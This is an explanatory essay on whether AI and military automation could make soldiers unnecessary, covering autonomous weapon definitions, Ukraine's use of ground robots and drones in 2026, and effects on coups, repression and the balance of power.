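# Could AI Make Soldiers Unnecessary? Automated Forces, Coups, Civil Wars and the Balance of Power

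## What would it mean for armed forces to need no people?

Military automation is the transfer of soldiers' work to machines and software. It is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has widened the range of work machines can do, from steering and navigation to recognising a target and deciding to attack it. Some computer scientists and military officers argue that automation could let a government, or a much smaller group, fight with hardly any soldiers. This would matter well beyond the battlefield, because states and rulers have always needed people to fight for them, and those people could run short, refuse orders or change sides.

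Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early version of the claim in *Robots in war*, an article for the World Economic Forum's meeting of January 2016. He compared Kalashnikov rifles with autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets with no person steering them. A million rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need an arms industry and practically a whole nation-state behind them. A million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people to acquire and program them". Russell calls a weapon scalable if its owner can increase its effect simply by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable because every extra rifle needs an extra soldier. Nuclear weapons are, and Russell put autonomous weapons in the same class.

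He concluded that weapons that need few people to operate them would shift power away from states and towards terrorists and criminal groups. He also concluded that they would suit a government that wanted to repress its own people, since nobody can bribe a machine or beg it for mercy. Much of the later argument about automated forces is over which effect would be stronger.

Russell told a House of Lords hearing in Britain that because an autonomous weapon by definition needs no human intervention, one person could launch as many as that person could afford (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He imagined tens of thousands, or conceivably millions, of small drones carrying grenades, each costing perhaps as much as a landmine (about £6). That price was a guess for a mass-produced weapon.

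The scaling argument covers only killing people, but armies also hold ground, guard borders and occupy cities. Russell himself set robotic tanks aside in an interview with Breaking Defense, a trade publication on military affairs, because a new American M1A2 tank cost around $9 million and there were far cheaper ways to flatten a city. The argument also counts the people who launch the weapons but not the people who make them. Yet Russell relied on the need for a factory when he told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a ban could work. He thought the armed group Islamic State could not have set up a plant making millions of drones without being detected. It could convert small numbers of civilian drones, but at that scale human pilots would do better than autonomy. So a few people who wanted to launch a million weapons would still need a state or an open arms market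 to supply them.

### Degrees of autonomy

Russell's arithmetic works only if weapons don't each need a person to attend to them, and most armed machines in use today still do. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs how the American military develops and uses such weapons, sorts them by what the operator still does. Its definitions may have changed since, because President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

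A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance. One example is the first-person-view drone, which both sides fly in Ukraine. Its pilot watches the picture from an onboard camera and guides the drone into the target. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the radio link, and most such machines then fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This is a large part of the military case for letting machines do more on their own. Semi-autonomous weapons already do more after launch. A homing missile, for example, steers itself, but only towards a target that a person has chosen.

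Under supervised autonomy, a machine picks and attacks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships works roughly this way. It tracks incoming missiles and can fire without anyone pressing a button, because a missile may arrive before the crew has time to decide. Frank Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, preferred to call Phalanx automatic and only a precursor to autonomous weapons, because it repeats preprogrammed actions against objects, from a fixed mounting and within tight limits. He also conceded that the distinction between automatic and autonomous is artificial and that autonomy is a continuum.

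A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no person supervising. The nearest existing example is probably Russia's V2U drone, which CSIS describes as fully autonomous. In the same paper, however, CSIS says that no country has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy, meaning a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds and identifies a target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition is broader. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if its methods are crude or a person supervises it. A missile sent to hunt for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, while one sent against a particular formation of tanks is not, because the operator has chosen the target.

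Outsiders can seldom check whether a weapon is autonomous. Russell told the House of Lords committee that the original adverts for Turkey's Kargu drone had promised autonomous attacks on people with the help of face recognition, and that Turkey's ambassador now denied the drone had ever been autonomous. The difference may be a matter of software, which an owner can change after an inspector leaves. Sauer thought that making a weapon fully autonomous might eventually require only changing a setting in the code.

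Governments also define "autonomous" differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, notes that no definition is internationally agreed. According to Russell, Britain reserved the term for machines that can act on a commander's broader intent, so its promise never to build autonomous weapons ruled out almost nothing. American officials require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people can exercise this judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually, so nobody has to approve each strike.

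### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

Autonomy is a property of individual weapons, so a force full of autonomous weapons might still employ many people. The claim that soldiers will become unnecessary can mean that a force will need no people in the line of fire, no people to choose targets, or no people at all, even in supply, repair and command.

Machines have made the clearest progress in taking over jobs in the line of fire. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Part of their appeal is that no crew needs rescuing when one is lost. When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran in April 2026, it used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to bring the two crew home. But drones protect soldiers only from the risks of the missions that drones fly. Russell told the Lords committee that people who say new weapons keep their own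 soldiers out of harm's way forget that the enemy will have the weapons too, a common mistake he called the "sole ownership fallacy". He thought it likely that remotely piloted drones had raised casualties among soldiers in Ukraine.

Machines can also take over the choice of targets while people stay in place. Phalanx, for example, is mounted on crewed ships and selects which missiles to target. The software that chooses targets may also be far from any weapon. CSIS argues that programs which combine sensor feeds and select targets for a whole force should themselves count as autonomous weapons. American doctrine is moving in this direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting principles that April to foresee systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.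 The revision concerns future systems, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

A fully automated military would need nobody to fight, command, supply or repair it. No country has such a force or anything close to one, and the American effort to field more robots is now creating military jobs. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would spread drones and robots across the services. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that the plan included new occupational specialties and career paths for the people who would work with the machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo that set 4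 December 2026 as the deadline for directing the services on career fields in robotics. The command is due to reach its initial operating capability by October 2027.

People often use evidence about the line of fire to draw conclusions about the whole force. The 80 percent figure is easy to misuse in this way because it counts strike missions, not the people needed to carry them out. CSIS reports that a single first-person-view drone typically takes three to six people to deliver: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. These people are now farther from the target, but the army still needs them.

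Writers about future weapons make a similar jump. In a 2016 article, Russell promised "no human pilots, no support personnel, no medical corps". A weapon that flies itself needs no pilot, and a force with nobody to wound needs few medics. But somebody still has to store, charge, arm, transport and repair a million machines, unless they are cheap enough to throw away after one use, as Russell had in mind. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* (2024), Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer who led soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq, expects autonomous units to press on past the burning wrecks of other machines, without resting or stopping to evacuate casualties. He expects only fuel and the wear of their hardware to limit them, but dealing with those limits is the work of supply and repair troops.

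The inference still has some merit. People in danger need others to protect, rescue and treat them, as the very large F-15E operation showed, so taking two aviators out of a cockpit can spare the work of hundreds. The size of the saving depends on how many new jobs the machines create, which can't be determined from the number of drones.

### What states and rulers have needed soldiers for

A country with more people to enlist could hold a longer front, absorb heavier losses and leave garrisons in the places it took. Population therefore mattered a good deal to the balance of power, the distribution of military strength that shapes what states can force on or refuse one another. Small states looked for allies, hired foreigners or gave way. They also looked for better weapons, and the hope that technology will make up for numbers is old. Hegseth named the project that is setting up his new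 command after the Battle of Agincourt, where in 1415 an outnumbered English army beat the French with the longbow. Vincent points out that France still won the war. England also had to keep finding men to serve as archers. Machines that replaced soldiers outright would let states use money, factories and software in place of population. Partial replacement would have some of the same effect, because a state short of recruits gains when one operator can do the work of several riflemen.

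An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The danger is a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, through force or the threat of it. Rulers have tried to guard against coups by setting up rival forces to watch each other, or by promoting loyal officers over able ones, which often weakened the army. A general plotting a coup likewise needs soldiers to seize the palace and other units to stand aside, and any of them may refuse or inform. With automated forces, a ruler would have fewer officers to fear, and a plotter who gained control of the machines would need fewer accomplices. Both would still depend on whoever can give the machines orders or alter their software.

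Rulers have also needed troops who would fire on crowds. Police can deal with a small protest, but when much of a city is in the streets, a government may have only the army left, and its soldiers may have friends and relatives in the crowd. Sometimes soldiers refuse orders, stand aside or change sides, which is called military defection. Because rulers have had to consider that possibility before ordering troops to fire, unarmed people have had some power over them. Salinas expects autonomous weapons to end that power. He writes that American soldiers learn they need not follow unlawful orders, whereas machines will not disobey, and that authoritarian governments will no longer have to worry that their forces might hesitate. His forecast concerns weapons that do not yet exist in the form he describes, and it assumes that they work and stay under the government's control. A ruler might get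 part of the benefit much sooner from remotely operated machines. Their operators can still refuse, but if a few hundred operators could do what once took ten thousand soldiers, the ruler would have far fewer people to persuade and could choose them for their loyalty.

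## How much of soldiers' work do machines do now?

The war in Ukraine is the main test of how much soldiers' work machines can already do. Small aerial drones watch the front so closely that almost any movement near it can be fatal, and Ukraine has too few soldiers to accept the losses. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported in February that front-line units were often at only 50 to 60 percent of full strength, and some were at 30 percent. In January, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave.

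Nearly every figure about the machines comes from the Ukrainian defence ministry or the brigades that operate them. They hold the records, but they also want to attract recruits and impress foreign partners, and outsiders have checked few of their claims.

### Supplies and the wounded

Ukraine's army now relies heavily on uncrewed ground vehicles, or ground robots, which a person usually steers remotely over a video link. Most look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*), and most are used for transport.

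*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) explains why the army needs robots to carry supplies. Trucks can bring ammunition, water and batteries only as far as a distribution point in the rear. From there, soldiers used to move the loads by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on their backs. Each transfer cut the size of the load and gave Russian drones another chance to spot it. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Robots took over the last part of the route, where a conventional vehicle would probably not survive.

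Units log completed missions in DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software, and Ukraine's defence ministry publishes the totals. The ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) counted more than 100,000 supply and evacuation missions between January and 20 August. Its *Robots at work* (2026) later gave the figure for the whole of August. The last column of the table shows each month's missions per day per kilometre of front, based on the length of 1,200 kilometres given in Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

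| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Missions per day per km of front |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 0.20 |
| February | 7,960 | 0.24 |
| March | 9,072 | 0.24 |
| April | 11,028 | 0.31 |
| May | 14,059 | 0.38 |
| June | 16,664 | 0.46 |
| July | 19,940 | 0.54 |
| August | 25,143 | 0.68 |

Ukraine's ground drones completed a record 31,398 missions in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). A year earlier the monthly figure was below 3,000, if Scripps News (2026) is right about autumn 2025. Even so, the October record averages only 0.84 missions a day per kilometre of front (31,398 ÷ 31 days ÷ 1,200 km).

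Even that small amount could matter, because there may be very few soldiers at the front to supply. Livingstone reported that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or roughly one or two per kilometre. A delivery every day or so could cover a good part of what one or two people use. Aerial drones also carry supplies, and Bidochko reports that heavy ones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition that reaches some of the most forward positions.

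Part of the rise in missions may come from better record-keeping. Fedorov said in June that the number of units reporting robot missions had risen from 117 to 230 in five months, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. Monthly missions also nearly doubled between January and May, so the average per unit stayed about the same (64 in January and 61 in May). The growth therefore came from more units using robots or more units recording their missions. Units had a reason to record them, because each logged success earns points they can spend on equipment in an official online market.

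The number of missions also overstates the number of soldiers saved. The ministry describes each mission as representing lives potentially saved, and President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in the spring that lives "were saved more than 22,000 times" in three months. But many of those trips would not have killed anyone if a soldier had made them. Some replaced only a fraction of a trip, since a pickup that could once drive up to a position would have carried several robots' loads.

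The mix of tasks robots do is clearer than the number of lives they save. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko. Khartiia, a National Guard corps that was also early to use robots, reports the same pattern. The 3rd Assault Brigade is better equipped than most, so the combat share across the front is probably no higher. If it were also 2 percent, the rate in October would have been about one robot combat mission per kilometre of front every two months.

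Robots now do much of the supply work in the leading units. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, ground robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries. The 3rd Assault Brigade belongs to the Third Army Corps, whose deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, claimed in June that robots now carried all of the corps's supplies. He made the claim in *Ми знайшли вирішення проблеми з браком людей на фронті* (2026), a column for the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal.

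The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. Across the whole front, ground robots handle no more than 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украина первой в мире вывела на фронт робота под управлением ИИ* (2026), a report from late November. Most wounded soldiers still leave on foot or by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike or motorcycle. The two figures may not count the same journeys, since a brigade's battlefield evacuation covers only the most dangerous stretch, but the gap is too wide to treat the brigade as typical of the army.

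Evacuation by robot is also slow, and many robots are lost. Bidochko describes a rescue near Pokrovsk in March 2026 on a route that commanders judged too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. A robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours. A drone hit it and it briefly lost contact with its operators, but the casualty survived. Another soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him out on a 64-kilometre journey. Bidochko argues that the rescue was worth the loss of the robots, because the alternative was to send rescue teams over the same ground repeatedly.

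Such losses help explain why the ministry keeps buying ground robots. By August it had contracted for more than 22,000, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. The army has far fewer, several thousand according to Noone, because orders take time to arrive and mines and drones keep destroying robots.

Russia uses ground robots too, but the figures on them come mostly from Ukraine. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, noted in November that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted 3,213 since 2022, a smaller number over a longer period. The sources may define a hit differently, or one may count the same robot more than once. Russia evidently has thousands of these machines, but neither total is good enough to compare the two fleets.

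### Robots that fight

In this war, machines kill mostly from the air. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's drone branch, claimed in June 2026 to have inflicted more than 100,000 Russian casualties in 358 days, or about 280 a day. *Over 100,000 invaders have been eliminated in past year* (2026), a report by the news site Censor.NET, describes them all as eliminated, but the figure given by the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, includes the wounded as well as the dead. The branch says it verifies each case in DELTA.

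The claim leaves out casualties from drones flown by other Ukrainian units and from artillery, mines and rifles, so it doesn't show what share of all casualties drones caused. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament who works on defence, estimated early in 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides.

Armed ground robots are much rarer, and most of the famous cases rely on accounts from the unit that took part. In late 2024 Khartiia carried out what Bidochko calls Ukraine's first fully robotised operation with ground drones. In the summer of 2025 two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and aerial drones of NC13, a robot unit in the 3rd Assault Brigade. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that his men took the position without a shot, and that no force had previously stormed a position and taken prisoners using only robots and drones. Kottasová,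 Tarasova-Markina and Butenko called the claim to be first "hard to corroborate" in *'Robots don't bleed'*.

The pilot in that operation sat miles away, so the two Russians surrendered to a person who was using machines. When Reuters visited NC13 about a year later, its deputy commander said that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's ground robots. They may well have been the same two men. If so, such surrenders had not become common.

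Late in 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that one robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days, needing only light maintenance and a battery recharge every two days. On that account, either the robot left its position more than 20 times or a person or another machine brought it power that often. The case comes closer than any other to a robot doing an infantryman's central job, which is to stay in a place and deny it to the enemy. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, doubted that robots could do this regularly. He told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory and compared them to tanks without infantry.

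In July 2026 the 123rd Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land a ground robot with a machine gun on Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast on the Black Sea. The robot rolled ashore and engaged targets. The brigade's soldiers said this was probably the first known mission in which one robot delivered another into combat. In August 2024, Ukrainian special forces from several units had raided the same spit, destroyed equipment and withdrawn. At the end of September 2026, Noone reported that the outcome of the robot raid was still unclear, so we don't know whether the robot achieved as much as the commandos.

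Noone describes a smaller action near Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, that may be a better guide to ordinary use. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and settled into some buildings. Ukrainian operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns, without sending infantry. The aerial drones gave the operators a view of the ground that a camera close to the road cannot.

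Robots fought on the largest scale in Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps's counter-offensive around Lyman in the second half of 2026. Ukrainian forces say the operation regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine appoints new commander of Third Army Corps*. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), citing the corps, reports that operators fired robot-mounted grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove the robots into the fortifications and blew them up. Large aerial drones carried other robots to the Russian rear. Unlike most of the earlier cases, this one shows robots taking part in an offensive that gained ground.

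How much the robots contributed is harder to judge. In 24 Kanal's interview *Ворог за нами не встигає*, Zhorin called the mass use of robots in combat one of the keys to the operation. He gave planning and secrecy as much credit, and also praised the preparation of the infantry, including brigades that had earlier lost positions. Well-trained infantry retook villages in the offensive, so it is weak evidence that armies can do without infantry.

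A later attack near Lyman may have been more ambitious. Russian channels circulated footage of an assault by 28 ground robots, which a Ukrainian news site dated to 28 October. By the Russian account, 18 of the robots carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, eight were rolling bombs, and Russian drones stopped them all. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, according to Defence24, and nobody had established whether Ukrainian infantry took part. Russia has an obvious interest in claiming that the assault failed but less reason to invent the assault itself, so the footage is some evidence that Ukraine now sends armed robots forward in large groups.

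The deputy commander of NC13, which uses these machines, told Reuters that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or trench as an infantry team can. He said factories also make too few of them for armies to send in swarms, as they do with aerial drones.

### The plan to replace a third of the infantry

The Third Army Corps has set the most definite target for replacing soldiers, but reports differ on whether robots would replace the soldiers themselves or take over some of their roles. Zinkevych told CNN in the spring that the goal was to replace a third of infantry with drones and robots during 2026. Scripps News reported in April that the corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, expected robots to take on up to a third of forward infantry roles. In September Reuters described the aim as replacing about a third of front-line troops by the end of the year.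 The difference matters because a corps could give robots a third of the roles and still keep every soldier, perhaps by resting them more often.

The corps says it has come close. Around the start of October, Novyny.LIVE's *Операция «Вивальди»* reported Zhorin as saying that ground operations had already allowed the corps to cut its front-line infantry by 30 percent. This is the outlet's paraphrase of an officer's claim about his own corps, with no starting number or outside check. The figure covers only people at the line of contact, so the cut could include soldiers who moved a few kilometres back to operate the robots.

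The corps was short of soldiers, so it would have had fewer infantry at the front even without robots. Zhorin had written in June that it did not have a single fully staffed brigade. The achievement would be to hold the same ground, or take more, with fewer infantry, and Operation Vivaldi suggests that the corps did. But the corps has unusually good troops and a commander who has promoted the idea for years, so other brigades would need to repeat the result before anyone could credit the robots.

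Its officers also disagree about how much of the job machines have already taken over. Biletskyi told Reuters that infantry now performs 10 percent of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat. Zhorin said drones might one day take on 70 percent of an infantryman's tasks at the line of contact. Much of the drop Biletskyi described may be work that armies have given up rather than handed to machines, since infantry now attacks and patrols less because of drones.

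Zhorin told Novyny.LIVE that it was too early to talk of machines completely replacing people on the battlefield, and he doubted that they ever would. He thought somebody would still have to control the line of contact and operate the robots.

### Who steers and who chooses the target

Nearly all of these robots are remotely operated weapons or vehicles, and their crews can stay far from the fighting only while a link connects them. Ukraine relies largely on Starlink, a foreign company's satellite internet service, for that link. Starlink is harder to jam than ordinary radio because its signal hops quickly between frequencies. In February 2026 it blocked the Russian army from using its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage. Tollast told Noone that the advantage may not last because Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service.

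Engineers hope that robots that drive themselves will no longer depend on a link to their operators, and two Ukrainian groups claim to have been the first to use such robots in combat. Novynarnia's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reported in December that the 429th Achilles Brigade had used robots with an AI navigation module at the end of August 2026, on a mission planned to last 17 hours. The module detects obstacles and judges whether ground is passable. Tencore, the manufacturer, called it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms. In late November a regiment of Khartiia made the same claim for a robot that had driven nearly 20 kilometres without an operator.

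Both tests fell short of the claims. Khartiia's soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand and built a three-dimensional model of it, so the robot was following a known road. Tencore was still working on a robot that could move without an operator, a radio link or satellite positioning. Noone reports that even drones with the latest machine vision have difficulty crossing the churned-up ground between the armies. Khartiia's soldiers valued the system mainly because an operator who steers less can watch for mines and drone ambushes. Less steering would reduce the work per robot and might in time let one operator handle several.

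Driving is also a different job from choosing whom to shoot. The robot on Kinburn Spit had an AI-assisted targeting system, but a person operated its gun remotely. Autonomy has gone further in the air. Full autonomy is increasingly common among both sides' aerial drones, according to Noone, though CSIS found none that met its stricter test. Nobody has published a reliable count of weapons in Ukraine that select their own targets. The missions and cases with known operators suggest that a person still chooses the target in most attacks.

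Some of the people who work most closely with the robots want humans to keep control of them. Zinkevych told CNN that ground robots need much faster development, but that a human must always make the final decision. He asked how anyone could be sure that an AI would tell friend from foe.

### Have the armies become smaller?

The Russian and Ukrainian armies use these machines most, but neither has shrunk by choice, which suggests that machines are not replacing soldiers outright. Zelensky put Ukraine's army at 880,000 people in January 2025, and analysts estimated a year later that it was still about 300,000 short. In September 2024, Vladimir Putin ordered the authorised size of Russia's active force raised to 1.5 million. Ukraine holds some sectors with 12 fighters but has a very large force behind the front. The Kyiv Independent reported that nearly every Ukrainian brigade has also added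 companies or battalions of ground-robot crews. Those crews need mechanics and workshops.

The same holds for the two largest military powers, though neither has tested its machines in a war like this one. In August 2023, three years before it announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, the United States launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. It had about 1.3 million people on active duty in both 2015 and 2025. China cut its forces by 300,000, to about two million, under a plan that Xi Jinping announced in 2015, but the cut was part of a general reorganisation and came before the current generation of drones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed four-legged robots, uncrewed aircraft and large uncrewed submarines, but a parade shows little about how many units can use them.

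Total troop numbers may be a poor early sign of automation, because an army at war will use every person it can get, and a peacetime army changes its size slowly and for political reasons. The number of soldiers needed to hold a given stretch of ground would change first. In Ukraine that number has fallen a long way in some sectors. Livingstone notes that 12 fighters for 5 to 10 kilometres is far below what NATO planners assumed in the Cold War. Drones, minefields and artillery account for much of the change, and ground robots help supply the few remaining soldiers. But the defence is also thin partly because Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its commanders might well put more in those positions if they had them.

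## What would it take to replace the people who remain?

In a thinly held Ukrainian sector, many more people support the few fighters by piloting drones, mending robots, packing supplies, watching sensor feeds and planning. A force without people would need machines for all these jobs. In 2026 machines can nearly do some of them, such as driving along a scouted road, but are a long way from doing others, such as searching a house.

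### Steering and choosing targets

Operators can avoid jamming by controlling a robot through a fibre-optic cable, according to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. But the cable limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. A robot that drove itself would need neither radio nor cable, but it would need a great deal of computing power to interpret rough terrain. Putting the computer on board makes the robot more expensive and complex, while putting it elsewhere means the robot needs a communication link again.

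Trials of self-driving military vehicles have given mixed results. Colonel Daniel Leard, who commands a brigade of the US 82nd Airborne Division, told Axios during an exercise in Louisiana that his autonomous land vehicles were "legitimately getting where they need to go". Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), had watched earlier vehicles drive themselves into ground too soft to bear them, and wrote in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024) that a farm gate had stopped one. Self-driving supply runs on known routes now look close, but crossing unfamiliar ground under fire does not.

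To choose a target, a machine has to recognise it and then judge whether to attack. Recognition no longer needs rare equipment. Russia built autonomous targeting into its Lancet attack drone with smuggled Western parts, including small Nvidia computers, according to the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. Russia claimed by mid-2024 that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets, but that figure covers all Lancets, not just those with autonomous targeting. Judgement has lagged behind. Watling saw robotic weapons keep shooting at targets they had already killed, because they were poor at understanding context.

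Weapons that do both jobs are still a small minority. In their Foreign Affairs essay *The Autonomous Battlefield*, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) estimate that thousands of drones have AI-assisted targeting, alongside millions that people steer. Petraeus is a retired American general who commanded US forces in Iraq.

### Holding and searching ground

Robert Tollast compared ground drones to tanks without infantry, and Watling describes what the infantry would still have to do. In his example, a 12-person squad has three fire teams. Two of them assault trenches and buildings and process prisoners, and robots can't replace them. The third provides covering fire, which robotic machine guns deliver better than human gunners. But someone has to stay near the robot, a second person has to be there in case the first is injured, and the squad's drone pilot, who is looking into goggles, shouldn't be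 alone either. So robots make the squad more lethal but don't necessarily make it smaller.

Ukrainian assaults divide the work in a similar way. Bomber drones and then first-person-view drones cut off a Russian position, according to a Defense One (2025) report on a later paper by Watling. Ukrainian forces then prefer to use robot-mounted weapons for sustained fire, because a gun firing from outside a prepared position is vulnerable to a strike. Robots also bring up materials for new shelters. But *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how attacking troops still have to close with the enemy and clear the ground.

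Defending a town also involves searching it. In *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, David Kirichenko (2026) argues that soldiers have to find and clear out small Russian groups that slip in. He cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who accepts that robots already take people off the front line but thinks current technology cannot replace them at scale. Kirichenko notes that even the robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days needed reloading every 48 hours.

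A machine that could search a building would have to climb stairs, open doors, move furniture and tell a hiding soldier from a hiding family. Robots with legs can already climb stairs, but wheels and tracks are faster over most surfaces, as Patrick Hinton, a British Army officer, noted in *Uncrewed Ground Systems* (2023), a paper for RUSI. An army can also adapt its own trenches to robots, though not the enemy's. The head of a Ukrainian foundation told the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* that trenches would need to be wider and smoother for robots to move through them.

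Armies may not have to replace infantry like for like, however, since drones and mines already help hold ground in Ukraine's 12-fighter sectors. They can't replace infantry in searching buildings, unless the attacker is willing to destroy a building along with whoever is inside.

### Supply, repair, planning and civilians

Ukraine wants robots to eventually handle all front-line logistics, but people still load them, charge them and bring them within range. Engineering work near the enemy is also shifting to robots. The Washington Times (2026) described an American demonstration in which an uncrewed vehicle towed and fired a mine-clearing charge by itself while a drone laid smoke.

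Repair is harder to automate, and more capable robots need more of it. A machine gun is simple enough for a battalion armourer to maintain. A robot that carries one also has a drive train, a power pack, sensors, radios and software, and Watling doubts that the mechanic who fixes its tracks will be able to debug its code. A damaged robot may be too heavy to lift, so the battalion needs a recovery vehicle with its own crew and upkeep. A repair machine would need to handle parts skilfully and diagnose unfamiliar damage. Cheap single-use drones avoid the need for repair, but factories have to make replacements.

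Software already helps with planning by sorting intelligence and suggesting targets, but it can create work as well as save it. The Reaper, a large American surveillance and attack drone, flies with a crew of two, and at first it seemed to need fewer people than conventional aircraft. The US military then found that the drone could collect far more imagery and signals than its crew could use. According to Watling, by the 2010s as many as 150 people could be involved in keeping one Reaper on station, many of them analysts. Later automation cut that number, but the analysis still takes far more people than earlier aerial reconnaissance did.

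Automation has made the least progress in dealing with civilians. Petraeus and Flanagan credit much of the fall in violence in Iraq after 2007 to a new strategy in which American soldiers cleared neighbourhoods and then lived there among Iraqis. The soldiers also set up walls, checkpoints and biometric identity cards. Machines could run much of the checkpoint system today. To do the rest of the soldiers' work, they would need to understand local disputes, win enough trust for people to inform on insurgents, and judge when to make an exception to a rule. A government that only wanted to frighten a population into obedience would need these abilities much less.

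### Why cheap prediction may make people more important

The best-known argument that people will stay necessary comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb, at the University of Toronto, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, now at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) treats machine learning as a way of making statistical prediction cheap. Georgia Tech's summary of their work divides a decision into data about a situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about the best response given one's goals, and an action. When prediction gets cheaper, armies will use more of it, and because each prediction is useful only with data and judgement, they will need more of those too. Economists call goods that are used together in this way complements. Cheaper coffee, for example, raises the demand for milk. Two goods are substitutes if one can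 do the other's job, as tea can for coffee.

Suppose software monitoring a road estimates a 90 percent chance that a van carries explosives. Whether to fire depends on how bad it would be to kill a family by mistake, compared with letting a bomb through. More data can make the estimate more accurate, but it can't settle that comparison. An army that goes from examining ten vans a day to ten thousand has to make many more of these decisions.

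Businesses also have to make judgements, but they work in a more orderly world. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) contrasts commerce, which rests on currencies, contracts and courts, with war, where adversaries deceive and coerce each other. Lindsay also expects AI to make armies more complex. More lethal weapons push units to spread out, and scattered units of different kinds are hard to coordinate in confused conditions. He thinks AI cannot make the hardest judgements, such as what is worth killing and dying for.

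The argument better explains why some people will remain than why many will. A commander could decide once how to weigh wrongly killing a family against missing a bomb, then apply that rule to ten thousand vans. The rule would handle odd cases badly, but the army would need only a few people to write it. Judgement can therefore become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. Lindsay's point about complexity gives a better reason to expect large staffs, though it depends on software remaining bad at coordination. Newer AI systems can compare plans and explain a choice, which goes beyond the statistical prediction that Goldfarb and Lindsay analysed, but somebody still has to give them their goals.

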